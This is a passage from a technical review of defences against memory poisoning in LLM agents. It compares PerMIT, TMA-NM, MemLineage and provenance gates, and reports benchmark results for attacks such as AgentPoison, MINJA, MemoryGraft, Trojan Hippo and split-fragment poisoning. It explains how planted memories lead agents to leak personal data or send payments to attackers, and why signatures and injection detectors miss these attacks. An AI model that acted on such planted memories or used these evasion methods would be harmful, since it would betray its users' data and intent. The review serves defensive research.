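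Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has verified both theorems for an agent with a single user. These proofs cover runs of any length, any strategy by the AI model and any attack, so they go further than Louck's bounded search and hand argument. Lean has not checked the paper proofs about combining batch approvals with the rest of the system or about sharing memories between users. It also can't establish that an agent's software behaves like the formal model. Jiang and colleagues offer the Lean files on request and plan to release them when the paper is published.

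PerMIT separates sensitive tools from *data tools*. By default, the protected model may send text it has written itself to a data tool without confirmation, which could leak data. In Unit 42's attack on Amazon's travel assistant, the assistant leaked booking details in a web address it requested. The same method could work in PerMIT if an operator classed web requests as data tools and the user let the model read a hostile instruction. Another optional setting prevents this by requiring confirmation for data tools too.

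### What an approval covers

A PerMIT approval applies to one value and one tool, and the agent can reuse it. It doesn't specify a task, a purpose, a time or the other values in the call. Suppose the user approved the customer list for the email tool last month to send it to a colleague, and separately approved a supplier's address for the same tool to send an invoice. The agent could now email the customer list to the supplier without asking, even though the user never approved that combination.

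Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They made approvals reusable to reduce interruptions, since the user then approves each value for each tool at most once, as long as the software keeps the confirmed copy. They suggest making approvals expire and reviewing related memories together, but haven't tested either.

TMA-NM's single-use authorisations rule out this kind of reuse, but as Louck defines them, they have no field for a message's contents. Approving an email to the supplier therefore doesn't determine which file the agent may attach.

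Maloyan and Namiot tie each approval to a hash of the whole action, including every argument, the destination and the memories that contributed to it. Changing an attachment, for example, would invalidate the approval. The owner has to review the whole action on a separate device, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may miss a malicious detail in a long description.

Narrower approvals permit fewer unintended actions but require more decisions. None of the three papers measures how well human users review approval requests. PerMIT can also use a language model to make the decisions, but Action Integrity then depends on that model's judgement, which the theorem doesn't cover.

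### What community endorsements establish

PerMIT can also pool approvals from many users. Each confirmation counts as a signed endorsement of an exact text for a particular tool. Once N different users have endorsed an entry, it becomes *community-confirmed*, and other users' agents can read it without asking again. A valid rejection freezes promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next eligible users who need it. If enough of them accept the entry, promotion can resume, and if enough reject it, the system removes it.

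Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt:

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N−f) + B

Here f is the number of identities the attacker controls, and q is the lowest chance that an honest reviewer rejects the poison. The second term, B, bounds the chance that a panel wrongly clears the entry. If an entry needs ten endorsements, the attacker supplies two, and honest reviewers each catch the poison half the time, the first term is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If they catch it only 10% of the time, the term rises to 43%. If they can't recognise it at all, the term is 100% and the bound gives no protection.

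The formula allows reviewers' mistakes to be correlated, but q has to hold even after all the earlier reviewers have missed the poison. If all the reviewers use the same model, one reviewer's mistake makes the next reviewer's more likely, and q could be close to zero. Requiring more endorsements wouldn't help much then, and it never reduces B, which depends on the panel. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend reviewers who use different models.

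For one illustrative set of reviewer error rates, an attacker's calculated chance of success is at most 0.896% per attempt. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would succeed about once on average, so the protocol also limits how many entries each identity can submit. These limits work only if the attacker can't create identities freely.

They also tested the system with communities of 12 to 90 agents that built up shared advice about telecom support tasks. None of the 12 hostile entries they submitted became community-confirmed, but the test didn't measure whether individual agents accepted those entries at an earlier stage. All the reviewers in each community came from a single model family. A community of 12 couldn't clear a disputed entry, because the panel rules required 20 acceptances.

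Even without an attacker, endorsements don't establish that an entry is true. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness", and that shared memory may contain inaccurate or hallucinated knowledge. Ten honest users could all endorse the same outdated rule. An entry that is correct for the users who endorsed it may also be wrong for someone else. For example, a supplier's bank details could be correct for the ten companies that endorsed them but wrong for an eleventh that deals with a different branch.

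### When the assumptions fail

In the table, "the provenance gate" is the one by Maloyan and Namiot.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Channel labels are correct. | An attacker's text gets the user's label, and every design here accepts it as trusted. The prefilled links that Microsoft found could cause this. |
| Tools are not compromised. | In TMA-NM, a false value from one approved tool can drive an action without a second confirmation. PerMIT treats tool outputs as untrusted, but a compromised email tool could still send an approved message somewhere else. |
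| The display is faithful. | The user approves one address and the software uses another. Single-use approvals limit how often this can happen but don't prevent it. |
| Approvals are sound. | A hostile value gains real authority. In TMA-NM and behind the provenance gate this lasts for one action, while in PerMIT the agent can reuse the value with the same tool. Enough mistaken endorsements make it available to the whole community. |
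| Every route passes through the checks. | A program changes memory or calls a tool directly, as the installation script did with Claude Code's memory files, and the gate never examines it. |
| The software finds every memory behind an action. | TMA-NM allows the action if it misses the only untrusted memory. The provenance gate refuses if it knows its list is incomplete, but it can't react to a source it never recorded. |

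## Experiments on how poison is written and what signatures alone stop

A signature check rejects entries from writers who lack a key, so how well it works against an attack depends on how the attacker gets text into memory. Researchers have tried methods ranging from editing the database to sending the agent an email. Most experiments measure how often an attack works on an agent with no integrity checks. A few test what signatures or logs achieve on their own, and the results are close to what we would expect from the cryptography.

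### What access each attack needs

*AgentPoison* (2024), an early attack, gives the attacker the most access. The attacker adds entries directly to an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base and chooses a trigger, a short string of words. A query containing the trigger then retrieves the planted entries. The attack targeted three agents, for driving, question answering and health records. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of the store. The agents' ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. Sharma cites a lower success rate from the same research, about 62%, which counts only attacks that worked from end to end.

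Signatures stop this attack if the signing key is out of reach, because the trigger then has no planted entries to retrieve.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) removed the need for database access with an attack called MINJA. It targets an agent whose users share one memory, and the attacker is another user typing queries. The agent stores its reasoning about each query and later retrieves similar records as worked examples. The attacker adds text to a harmless question that leads the agent to write out *bridging steps*, which connect the question to the conclusion the attacker wants. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the added text until the agent reasons the same way without it. The resulting record looks ordinary, and the agent can retrieve it when a victim asks a similar question. Sharma cites a storage rate of about 98% for MINJA and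 an overall success rate between 76% and 99%.

The agent writes these records itself, so it would also sign them. Among other measures, the MINJA paper recommends isolating memories, which would keep one user's records, signed or not, away from another user's questions.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false experiences in an agent's memory. The attacker must control a file the agent will read, such as a software project's README, but doesn't directly alter the memory or anyone's queries. The file contains invented records of successful tasks, along with executable code, and the agent adds the records to its store of past experience. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves them and copies the unsafe procedure they describe. According to Sharma, ten poisoned records in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved.

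A signature check would catch these records if the code in the README wrote them straight to the database, because they would lack valid signatures, like the notes that the installation script planted in Claude Code. If the agent saved the records in the usual way, they would pass the check. *MemoryGraft* proposes cryptographic attestation as a defence, but this works only in the first case.

Several attacks from 2026 require only a document or a tool result. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), the attacker sends an email, and the agent silently saves part of it to memory when it reads the inbox. The entry does nothing until the user discusses finance, health, law, tax or identity in a later session, when the agent sends the user's personal information to the attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also studies such "sleeper" entries, which resurface in unrelated sessions. An earlier attack, Zombie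 Agents, described in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), uses malicious web pages to plant instructions in the memory of agents that search the web.

Louck recreated two of these attacks as test scenarios for eight models. Without a defence, the models took the attacker's action in 78% of the Trojan Hippo runs and 41% of the MemoryGraft runs. These rates apply to his scenarios rather than the original experiments, but they compare the two attacks on the same models with the same measure.

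*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, defines the attacker's access most precisely. It represents a memory update as:

M_t = U( M_{t−1}, τ_t )

M_t is the memory after session t, τ_t is the record of everything that happened in the session, and U is the processing that the memory software applies to that record, such as extracting facts or merging entries. The attacker alters a tool result during one session but leaves the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results unchanged. The altered result becomes part of τ_t, and U can carry it into memory. If it does, software that signs the output of U will also sign the poison.

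The last column of this table assumes that the attacker doesn't have a signing key.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Who writes the entry | Result of a signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | The memory database | The attacker | Rejected |
| MINJA | Their own queries to a shared agent | The agent | Accepted |
| MemoryGraft | A file the agent reads | The agent, or code it runs | Accepted, unless the code bypasses signing |
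| Trojan Hippo | An email | The agent's memory software | Accepted |
| MemoryDojo | One tool result | The agent's memory software | Accepted |

*When Agents Remember Too Much* observed in July 2026 that research on defences had concentrated on attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA. A defence that looks strong against AgentPoison may therefore give little protection against an attack delivered by email.

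### How often agents store the poison

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks that arrive through material the agent reads while working. They ran it on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the user gives the agent a task that involves a poisoned file, message or web page, and a second language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the second, the user asks a related question, and the second model checks whether the agent's response follows the stored instruction.

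The attacks fall into six classes, most of which exploit the write channels described earlier:

- **Explicit command:** a direct instruction to remember something.
- **Conditional command:** an instruction that waits for the user's reply, as in the Gemini attack.
- **Repetition:** the same claim in several wordings, aimed at the session summary.
- **Plausible fact:** a false policy or preference, with no command.
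- **False precedent:** an invented record of a past task that succeeded.
- **Skill insertion:** a hostile step in a saved procedure. OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so only Hermes faced this class.

In the results, "stored" is the share of all attempts that put the instruction into memory, and "followed" is the share of stored entries that later affected a response.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed |
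|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate, the share of attempts that stored the poison, of 50.46% across the two agents. The average retrieval success rate, which measures how often the agents "followed" the poison, was 41.05%.

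Within each class, multiplying the storage rate by the rate at which the agent followed the stored instruction gives the share of attempts in which the full attack succeeded. That share averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Storage rates alone can be misleading. OpenClaw stored the conditional command 68% of the time, only slightly less often than Hermes, but the full attack succeeded in about 9% of attempts on OpenClaw and 71% on Hermes.

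Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs, since both ran the same model. Hermes saves material more freely and starts to compact its memory at only 2,200 characters, which an attacker can reach with a short document. It also loads its saved memory automatically, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry. The gap is clearest for the plausible fact, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of attempts and Hermes in 65%.

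MPBench does not test signatures, but its attackers can't write to memory directly, so every successful write in the table came from the agent. If the agent signed its own entries, a signature check would accept all of them. On this evidence, an operator would gain more from stricter rules about what to save and when to load it than from signatures.

The rates may not carry over to other systems. Dash and colleagues tested one model and used another to generate the cases from templates. For email, Slack and web browsing, they placed the poisoned text beside the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. The label could make an agent more cautious than it would be with a real web page.

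### What injection detectors missed

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. They grouped the first three attack classes as "strong-signal" attacks, which contain a recognisable command or pattern, and the other three as "weak-signal" attacks, which look like ordinary content.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged |
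|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks.

Training on examples of memory poisoning helped only a little. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18% to 47%, but its detection of strong-signal attacks fell from 52% to 48%, and it flagged more harmless inputs. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62% after Dash and colleagues adapted it. They conclude that the weakness is structural, because a detector that reads only the incoming text has no record of what the agent is authorised to store.

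### Notes that are harmless one at a time

Detectors and signatures usually examine one entry at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that exploit this by splitting the harmful content across several entries. One note might say that a company has two deployment environments, another might say that the newer one is faster, and a third might give an address for the newer one. Each is a plausible thing to remember. If the agent retrieves all three when the user asks for the fastest deployment, it may send the company's software to that address, which belongs to the attacker's server.

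The benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases. Besides the split attacks, it includes single harmful entries and dormant entries that take effect only in particular situations, such as when the user asks for a monthly report. The poison arrives through user input, tool results or messages from other agents. Gao and colleagues ran every case on ten models and three types of memory, and counted an attack as successful only when the final response matched the attacker's target. Their rates therefore cover the whole attack, unlike MPBench's storage rates.

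Without a defence, attacks succeeded 62.55% of the time on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 54.67%, and GPT-5 the highest, 66.87%. The same models completed 94.40% of tasks correctly when their memory was clean, so most of the bad responses were due to the poison rather than general unreliability.

Checking each new entry for consistency before storing it worked best against single entries:

| Type of attack | No defence | Consistency check at writing |
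|---|---|---|
| Single harmful entry | 45.37% | 4.77% |
| Split across several entries | 51.73% | 22.54% |
| Dormant until a certain situation | 76.72% | 27.80% |

To find out whether the fragments really worked together, Gao and colleagues removed entries from what the software had retrieved and ran the request again. For two fragments, they calculated an interaction score:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Δ₁ and Δ₂ measure how much the response changes when each fragment is removed alone, and Δ₁₂ measures the change when both are removed. If the harmful response needs both fragments, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so Ω is positive. If the fragments act independently, Ω is zero. Ω averaged 0.176. Removing the whole set of fragments turned 88.9% of the poisoned responses into clean ones.

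A split attack works only if the software retrieves all the fragments together. With write-time defences in place, 38.59% of split attacks got into memory but failed because the software didn't retrieve the complete set. When it did, the fragments caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases. Ranking sources by reliability at retrieval cut the success rate of split attacks to 17.04%, probably because losing one fragment is enough to make the attack fail. The same method barely affected single-entry attacks, which still succeeded 43.70% of the time. A combination of defences worked best, cutting the success rate of split attacks to 11.64%.

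Gao and colleagues didn't test signatures either, but every fragment would pass a signature check because the fragments are harmful only in combination.

### Authentication tags tested alone

Sharma tested SMSR's tags without its sampling-and-voting component. His agent answers questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as its spending limits and how long it keeps data. The memory starts with ten genuine, tagged policies. The attacker adds one or three false policies, and the attack succeeds if the agent gives the false answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge.

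| Attack | No defence | Content filter | Tags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries written directly to the database | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% |
| The same, worded to evade content filters | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| False entries from a legitimate user | 93–100% | Not applicable | 93–100% |

The tags stopped all direct writes but gave no protection against a legitimate user. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without them. The content filter, which checked for suspicious keywords, unusual text and odd meanings, did little to stop either kind of direct write.

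Each percentage in the table comes from a single run of 15 scenarios, so 93% and 100% differ by one answer. When Sharma turned the tags on, success rose from 93% to 100% in one test of entries from a legitimate user and fell from 100% to 93% in another. Neither change shows that the tags had an effect. Even if the 15 scenarios were a random sample of company questions, 14 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 99%.

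The small sample matters less for the 0% results, because the software discards untagged entries before the model reads them and the outcome doesn't depend on how the model responds. The software did this in all 105 runs with untagged entries. In a repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten scenarios, the attack success rate again fell to 0%, from 100%.

Sharma also ran a more realistic attack, in which the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false memory itself. The agent tagged this memory like any other entry, and it was among the memories available for the victim's question in all 150 trials. Without a defence, the agent then gave the false answer 65.3% of the time. Sharma compared this result with the complete SMSR system, not with tags alone, but tags alone could not have removed any of these entries because they all had valid tags.

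The drop from over 93% to 65.3% comes from the attack, not any protection. A false policy in the attacker's clean wording is more persuasive than what the agent writes down after a conversation. Experiments that place finished poison in the memory store may therefore overstate how often an attacker without database access would succeed.

### Signatures with a Merkle log

Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage's signatures and Merkle log without its lineage records. This signature-only condition stopped one of three families of attack.

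| Attack family | Whose key signs the entry | No defence | Signatures and log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger entries, modelled on AgentPoison | An unregistered writer's | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| False experiences, modelled on MemoryGraft | The agent's | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Hostile text that the agent summarises | The agent's | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

Signatures stopped one attack family out of three because of how Ouyang and Hou decided whose key signs each entry, so the result doesn't estimate the share of attacks that signatures stop. If they had assumed that MemoryGraft's executable code wrote its records without the agent's key, signatures would have stopped two families. The test program follows a fixed script with no live model, and 1,000 repeats produced identical files. Ouyang and Hou describe the first family as a sanity check. The test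 does confirm that the software implements the design correctly.

A second scripted test shows how the record of a memory's source can be lost. In the first session, the agent retrieved a supplier's document from outside the organisation and saved a summary under the user's key. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed an email that the attacker wanted. When signatures were the only check, the summary counted as trusted and had no recorded parent, so the email was sent.

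In the same two-session task without a defence, live models sent the email less often than the script did: gpt-5.3-codex sent it in 25% of 20 trials, gpt-5.4-mini in 20% of ten, and gpt-5.2 never. Ouyang and Hou ran their three attack families once each on gpt-5.3-codex, pairing the poisoned memory with an unrelated user request. The model did not act on instructions that had nothing to do with the request, and every attack failed even with no defence. These runs therefore can't show whether signatures help.

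Ouyang and Hou also used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with six combinations of a banking task and an attack. With the benchmark's default attack, one of the six succeeded against the undefended agent and one against the agent with signatures. They then told the agent to trust workflow records in tool output and made the injected text look like such a record. After these changes, all six attacks succeeded both with and without signatures.

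These identical scores are unsurprising because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions. Its hostile text comes in through a tool during the task, so a signature on stored memories has nothing to check. The results show that a permissive agent is easy to hijack, but they are weak evidence about signatures.

### Removing the log

Louck removed the parts of TMA-NM one at a time to measure what each contributes. The complete system stopped every attack in this test and completed 96% of legitimate tasks. Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither figure.

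The gate never reads the log, so removing the log couldn't have changed a decision. Adding such a log to an agent without also adding a gate should not reduce the number of successful attacks.

The log may still be useful, because no attacker in the test tried to rewrite history and no investigator tried to reconstruct it. The comparisons by Sharma and by Ouyang and Hou also omit the attacks that logs can expose and signatures can't, which are deleting a genuine entry and restoring an old copy of the store. The case for tamper-evident logs therefore still rests on the cryptography, and no experiment has measured how much they help after a real break-in.

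## Experiments on defences that restrict actions

Signatures fail against most memory poisoning because the agent signs the poison itself. An action gate is designed on the assumption that some poison will reach the memory, and it restricts the actions that poison can trigger. An untrusted note may help the agent answer a question, but it can't by itself authorise a payment, a data transfer or a change of settings. Four such systems have trials published by their designers: MemLineage, the non-amplification gate of Xu and colleagues, Louck's TMA-NM, and PerMIT, which also hides untrusted notes from the planning model until somebody approves them. No attacks succeeded in the main results reported for any of the four.

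A gate with fixed rules always makes the same decision for the same labels, so zero successful attacks over thousands of runs may show only that the code works as designed. It is harder to tell whether the labels would be correct in practice and whether the gate could always identify the memory that led to an action.

### Results when the labels are correct

In Ouyang and Hou's scripted test, MemLineage stopped all three attack families, while signatures alone stopped one. It also allowed all four legitimate workflows, including two in which the agent used an outside document to answer a question. These runs used the Coarse setting, so no judge model had to estimate influence.

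Xu and colleagues tested whether a model preserves the source of a text when it condenses the text into a memory. In the first of two tasks, the agent reads outside content and a model writes a memory of it. In the second, the agent retrieves that memory and may take a high-risk action that the user never requested. They prompted six models to write useful memories but did not mention tracking sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

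Hiding a source didn't always lead to a successful attack. In the AgentDojo scenarios, memories written by the small model Qwen2.5-3B hid the source 99% of the time but produced the attacker's action in only 8% of cases. Memories written by Qwen2.5-14B produced it in 49%. On 30 synthetic attacks, the success rate was 93.3% with Qwen2.5-14B and 100% with Llama 3 8B.

When its metadata was intact, the non-amplification gate blocked all of these attacks and allowed every action the user had confirmed. It also blocked all 629 attacks that Xu and colleagues derived from recorded AgentDojo runs. If those attacks were a random sample, the true attack success rate would probably be below 0.5%.

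The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because, in these trials, every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. The gate requires a confirmation for exactly these high-risk actions, so it could separate legitimate actions from attacks by checking the same field that defined the two groups. Xu and colleagues say their measure of legitimate use covers confirmed actions, not general task quality.

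Louck's benchmark covers twelve fields of work, from payroll to healthcare, and five kinds of consequential action. He ran it on eight models from six companies. The direct attack stores hostile text unchanged. The laundering attacks pass the text through the agent's own summary, a trusted tool or several sources that appear to agree.

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering succeeds | Uncorroborated legitimate action runs automatically |
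|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Single-session data tracking, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM (origin labels) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All five versions completed every legitimate action that trusted sources had corroborated. The last column covers legitimate actions based only on an untrusted source, for which TMA-NM prompts the user first. No attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 runs of each kind, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2% for each. The benchmark gave each memory its correct origin, so the result doesn't measure how often real software would mislabel a memory's origin.

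### What each part contributes

Removing TMA-NM's log had made no difference, but removing either of two other parts did. Louck attacked the agent with openly hostile memories, disguised ones, and ones written by an attacker who knew the design. Without origin labels, these attacks succeeded 44%, 28% and 22% of the time, the same rates as with no defence. Without *elevation*, the step by which independent trusted parties can approve an outside value, every attack still failed, but the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%. Origin labels therefore provide the security in this design, and elevation lets the agent act on legitimate outside information.

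Writing the source into the memory's text does not replace a label. When Xu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B to include readable source notes but left the gate off, 96.7% of synthetic attacks succeeded, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary prompt. A gate on its own stopped every synthetic attack, but without reliable records of what the user had confirmed, it also refused every legitimate action.

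PerMIT's remaining risk lies with whoever decides what to approve. Jiang and colleagues tested several deciders on Trojan Hippo, the benchmark in which a hostile email stays dormant in memory until the user raises a sensitive subject. They placed each email in untrusted memory and ran the agent in a later session. They also tried to pass the attacker's address from the memory reader to the email tool, in case the agent never attempted it. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate, then the average score on ordinary memory tasks.

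| Who approves | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PerMIT, ordinary retrieval | 0% / 86% | 10% / 73% | 80% / 68% | 20% / 99% |
| Accepts everything | 0% / 97% | 10% / 93% | 10% / 91% | 0% / 89% |
| Always decides correctly | 0% / 97% | 0% / 93% | 0% / 91% | 0% / 89% |
| The agent's own model | 0% / 93% | 0% / 88% | 0% / 91% | 0% / 83% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0% / 87% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 78% | 0% / 79% |
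| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0% / 83% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% |

The most informative row is the one where every request is accepted, because even there at most 10% of attacks succeeded. Jiang and colleagues explain that the reader sometimes returned a clean result or refused the attack, so the harmful text didn't always reach the decider. The zeros in the lower rows may therefore be based on very few hostile requests, and they are weak evidence that a small model can recognise an attack.

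The 4-billion-parameter verifier wrongly rejected 32% of Kimi's requests, and Kimi's average score was 71%, compared with 91% when every decision was correct. The larger of the two verifiers wasn't consistently better. Jiang and colleagues advise testing a small verifier with the specific agent it will check.

In tests on three further models, no attack succeeded against PerMIT either. Without a defence, attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time on Qwen 3.6 27B and up to 75% on Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its result isn't evidence that PerMIT works. The benchmark has only 20 test attacks for each type of memory, so a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about 16%.

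### Live agents and published attacks

In the live-model version of Ouyang and Hou's supplier-document task, MemLineage cut the attack success rate from 25% to zero for gpt-5.3-codex and from 20% to zero for gpt-5.4-mini. The second drop is only two emails in ten trials and could easily be due to chance.

They also put MemLineage's gate between a live agent and its tools in the six AgentDojo banking cases. The gate stopped the one default attack that had succeeded without a defence. It also stopped all six attacks that had succeeded against the permissive agent, which trusted workflow records in tool output.

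The number of user tasks completed depended heavily on what the gate did after blocking a call. In the six cases with the permissive agent, the agent completed only two tasks when the gate simply refused the call, the same number as with no defence. Removing the untrusted text and asking the agent to try again raised this to four, but the gate blocked 31 calls because the agent kept repeating the attacker's request. Replacing the attacker's account number or amount with the correct one also resulted in four completed tasks, with only four blocked calls.

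The correct values came from the benchmark's own answer to each task. Ouyang and Hou used them in place of authenticated data, such as a bank's invoice records, which a real agent would need. Because AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, this trial didn't test whether a label survives weeks of storage and rewriting.

Louck's test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, comes closer to that. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without TMA-NM and in none with it. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without TMA-NM, and the one failure was a formatting error by the model. But the test is narrow because all 96 attack runs came from two scenarios.

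In a longer loop, agents looked up information over several turns before acting. Undefended agents fetched a poisoned value and acted on it in 62% of 128 runs, while agents with TMA-NM never did.

Louck also rebuilt four published attacks as scenarios in his own test software. Besides Trojan Hippo and MemoryGraft, they included MemMorph, which disguises hostile records as technical facts to change which tool the agent picks, and an attack that plants a trigger through ordinary conversation. The attacks succeeded in 38% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. The agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without TMA-NM.

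Trojan Hippo results can't be used to rank TMA-NM against PerMIT, because the attack's success rate without a defence varied widely between studies and models. Louck's version succeeded in 78% of runs across his eight models. Jiang and colleagues recorded no successes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with any type of memory, but an 80% success rate on Kimi K2.5 with two of the memory types. The benchmark's creators had reported rates as high as 85% to 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini, two models that Jiang and colleagues did not include.

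### Missing and false labels

Xu and colleagues damaged the gate's metadata on purpose, using scenarios from recorded AgentDojo runs. They removed some records and falsified others.

| Damage to the metadata | Attacks that succeed | Confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of source records missing | 0% | 89% |
| 20% of source records missing | 0% | 81% |
| 20% of confirmations missing | 0% | 78% |
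| 10% of sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of actions relabelled as low-risk | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing records made the gate refuse legitimate actions but didn't let attacks through. Forged confirmations and false risk labels let attacks through at about the same rate as records were falsified. Xu and colleagues falsified records at random, but an attacker who could forge the confirmation for their own entry would presumably succeed almost every time.

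Relabelling sources as user history had no effect because high-risk actions require a confirmation, and user history doesn't count as one. The gate would refuse an unconfirmed payment whether the memory came from a stranger or from the user. The results of these high-risk tests therefore depended mostly on the confirmation record, so they are weak evidence of how well the system traces sources.

The gate can also fail to find a genuine memory. Xu and colleagues stored 20 similar memories alongside the confirmed one. When the software retrieved ten memories, the gate allowed only 79% of the confirmed actions, because the confirmed memory was often not among the ten. Retrieving 20 raised this to 99%. No attack succeeded in either case.

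Jiang and colleagues found a bug in one of Trojan Hippo's defences. This defence marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads outside content, and should then block all outgoing email. With GLM-5, 4 of 40 attacks still succeeded, because the email search function updated one record of the session's trust while the sending function checked another. Jiang and colleagues can't tell from the logs whether poisoned memories caused those four emails. Either way, the emails got through because of a fault in the code, not in the policy.

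### How the rival defences were built

Each of these systems did better than the systems it was compared with, but its own designers ran the tests. In many cases, they had also written the systems used for comparison.

The clearest problem is with Louck's stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES. It treats long-term memory as clean and authorises whatever the agent retrieves, so it fails by construction, and its success rates of 84% and 68% are the same as the undefended agent's. Louck presents this as a structural weakness of defences that track data only within a session. Jiang and colleagues object that the result applies to the configuration he tested and doesn't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail.

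Louck tested content detectors more fairly by having a language model score each memory for maliciousness and trying the full range of thresholds on three models. When the threshold was loose enough to allow every legitimate action, 26% of laundering attacks got through. A threshold strict enough to cut this to 4% also blocked two-thirds of legitimate actions. Tuning the threshold would therefore not have closed the gap with TMA-NM.

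Xu and colleagues compared their gate with filters that search for fixed words and phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Their prompt filter stopped none of the synthetic attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, because summarising had removed the phrases it looks for. A broader content filter, which also looked for terms such as web addresses and payments, cut the success rate with Qwen2.5-14B's memories from 93% to 20%, but it also blocked half of the confirmed actions. It stopped none of a second set of attacks with more indirect wording. Trained detectors might do better. Xu and colleagues left for future work a comparison with the official versions of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, the last of which limits the tools an agent may use.

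One of their comparisons also added the gate and changed the prompt for writing memories at the same time. In the AgentDojo scenarios with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, the undefended agent completed 1 of 24 confirmed tasks and the protected agent completed all 24. A gate can only block actions, so it can't explain this improvement. The different prompt probably produced memories that kept details the tasks needed.

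Jiang and colleagues used the defences supplied with Trojan Hippo and rebuilt two others. One of the rebuilt defences is an auditor that originally rewrote suspicious records, but their version only discards them. The systems they compared also search memory in different ways, so PerMIT's higher scores on ordinary tasks may be partly due to its reader. GPT-5.4 scored ten points lower with PerMIT than with ordinary retrieval, even when every approval was correct.

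### The dispute over lineage

Ouyang and Hou report that lineage stopped every attack in their main test, while Louck reports that it let through 47% of laundering attacks. Both results can be right because the tests used different versions of lineage.

In Louck's test, the agent's summary loses its link to the hostile source, and his lineage baseline treats a memory without a link as trusted, as MemLineage does by default. In Ouyang and Hou's main test, however, MemLineage's Coarse setting recorded every retrieved entry as a parent, so rewording a memory couldn't remove the link. Louck's result for summaries therefore doesn't apply to that setting, as long as the software detects what the agent reads.

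Ouyang and Hou agree that a missing link to an untrusted parent is dangerous. Attacks they designed bypassed MemLineage's default rules in three ways: leaving the untrusted parent unrecorded, diluting its estimated influence, and summarising repeatedly. Stricter settings stopped all three, but they also stopped one of the four legitimate workflows, a reminder that the user had given directly.

Louck also tested a stricter *default-deny* rule, which allows an action only if it has a clear link to a trusted source. He compared it with the usual *default-allow* rule on three models.

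| Result | Lineage, default-allow | Lineage, default-deny | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through the agent's summary | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack through a trusted tool | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Attack through manufactured agreement | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate actions allowed, clear source | 100% | 100% | 100% |
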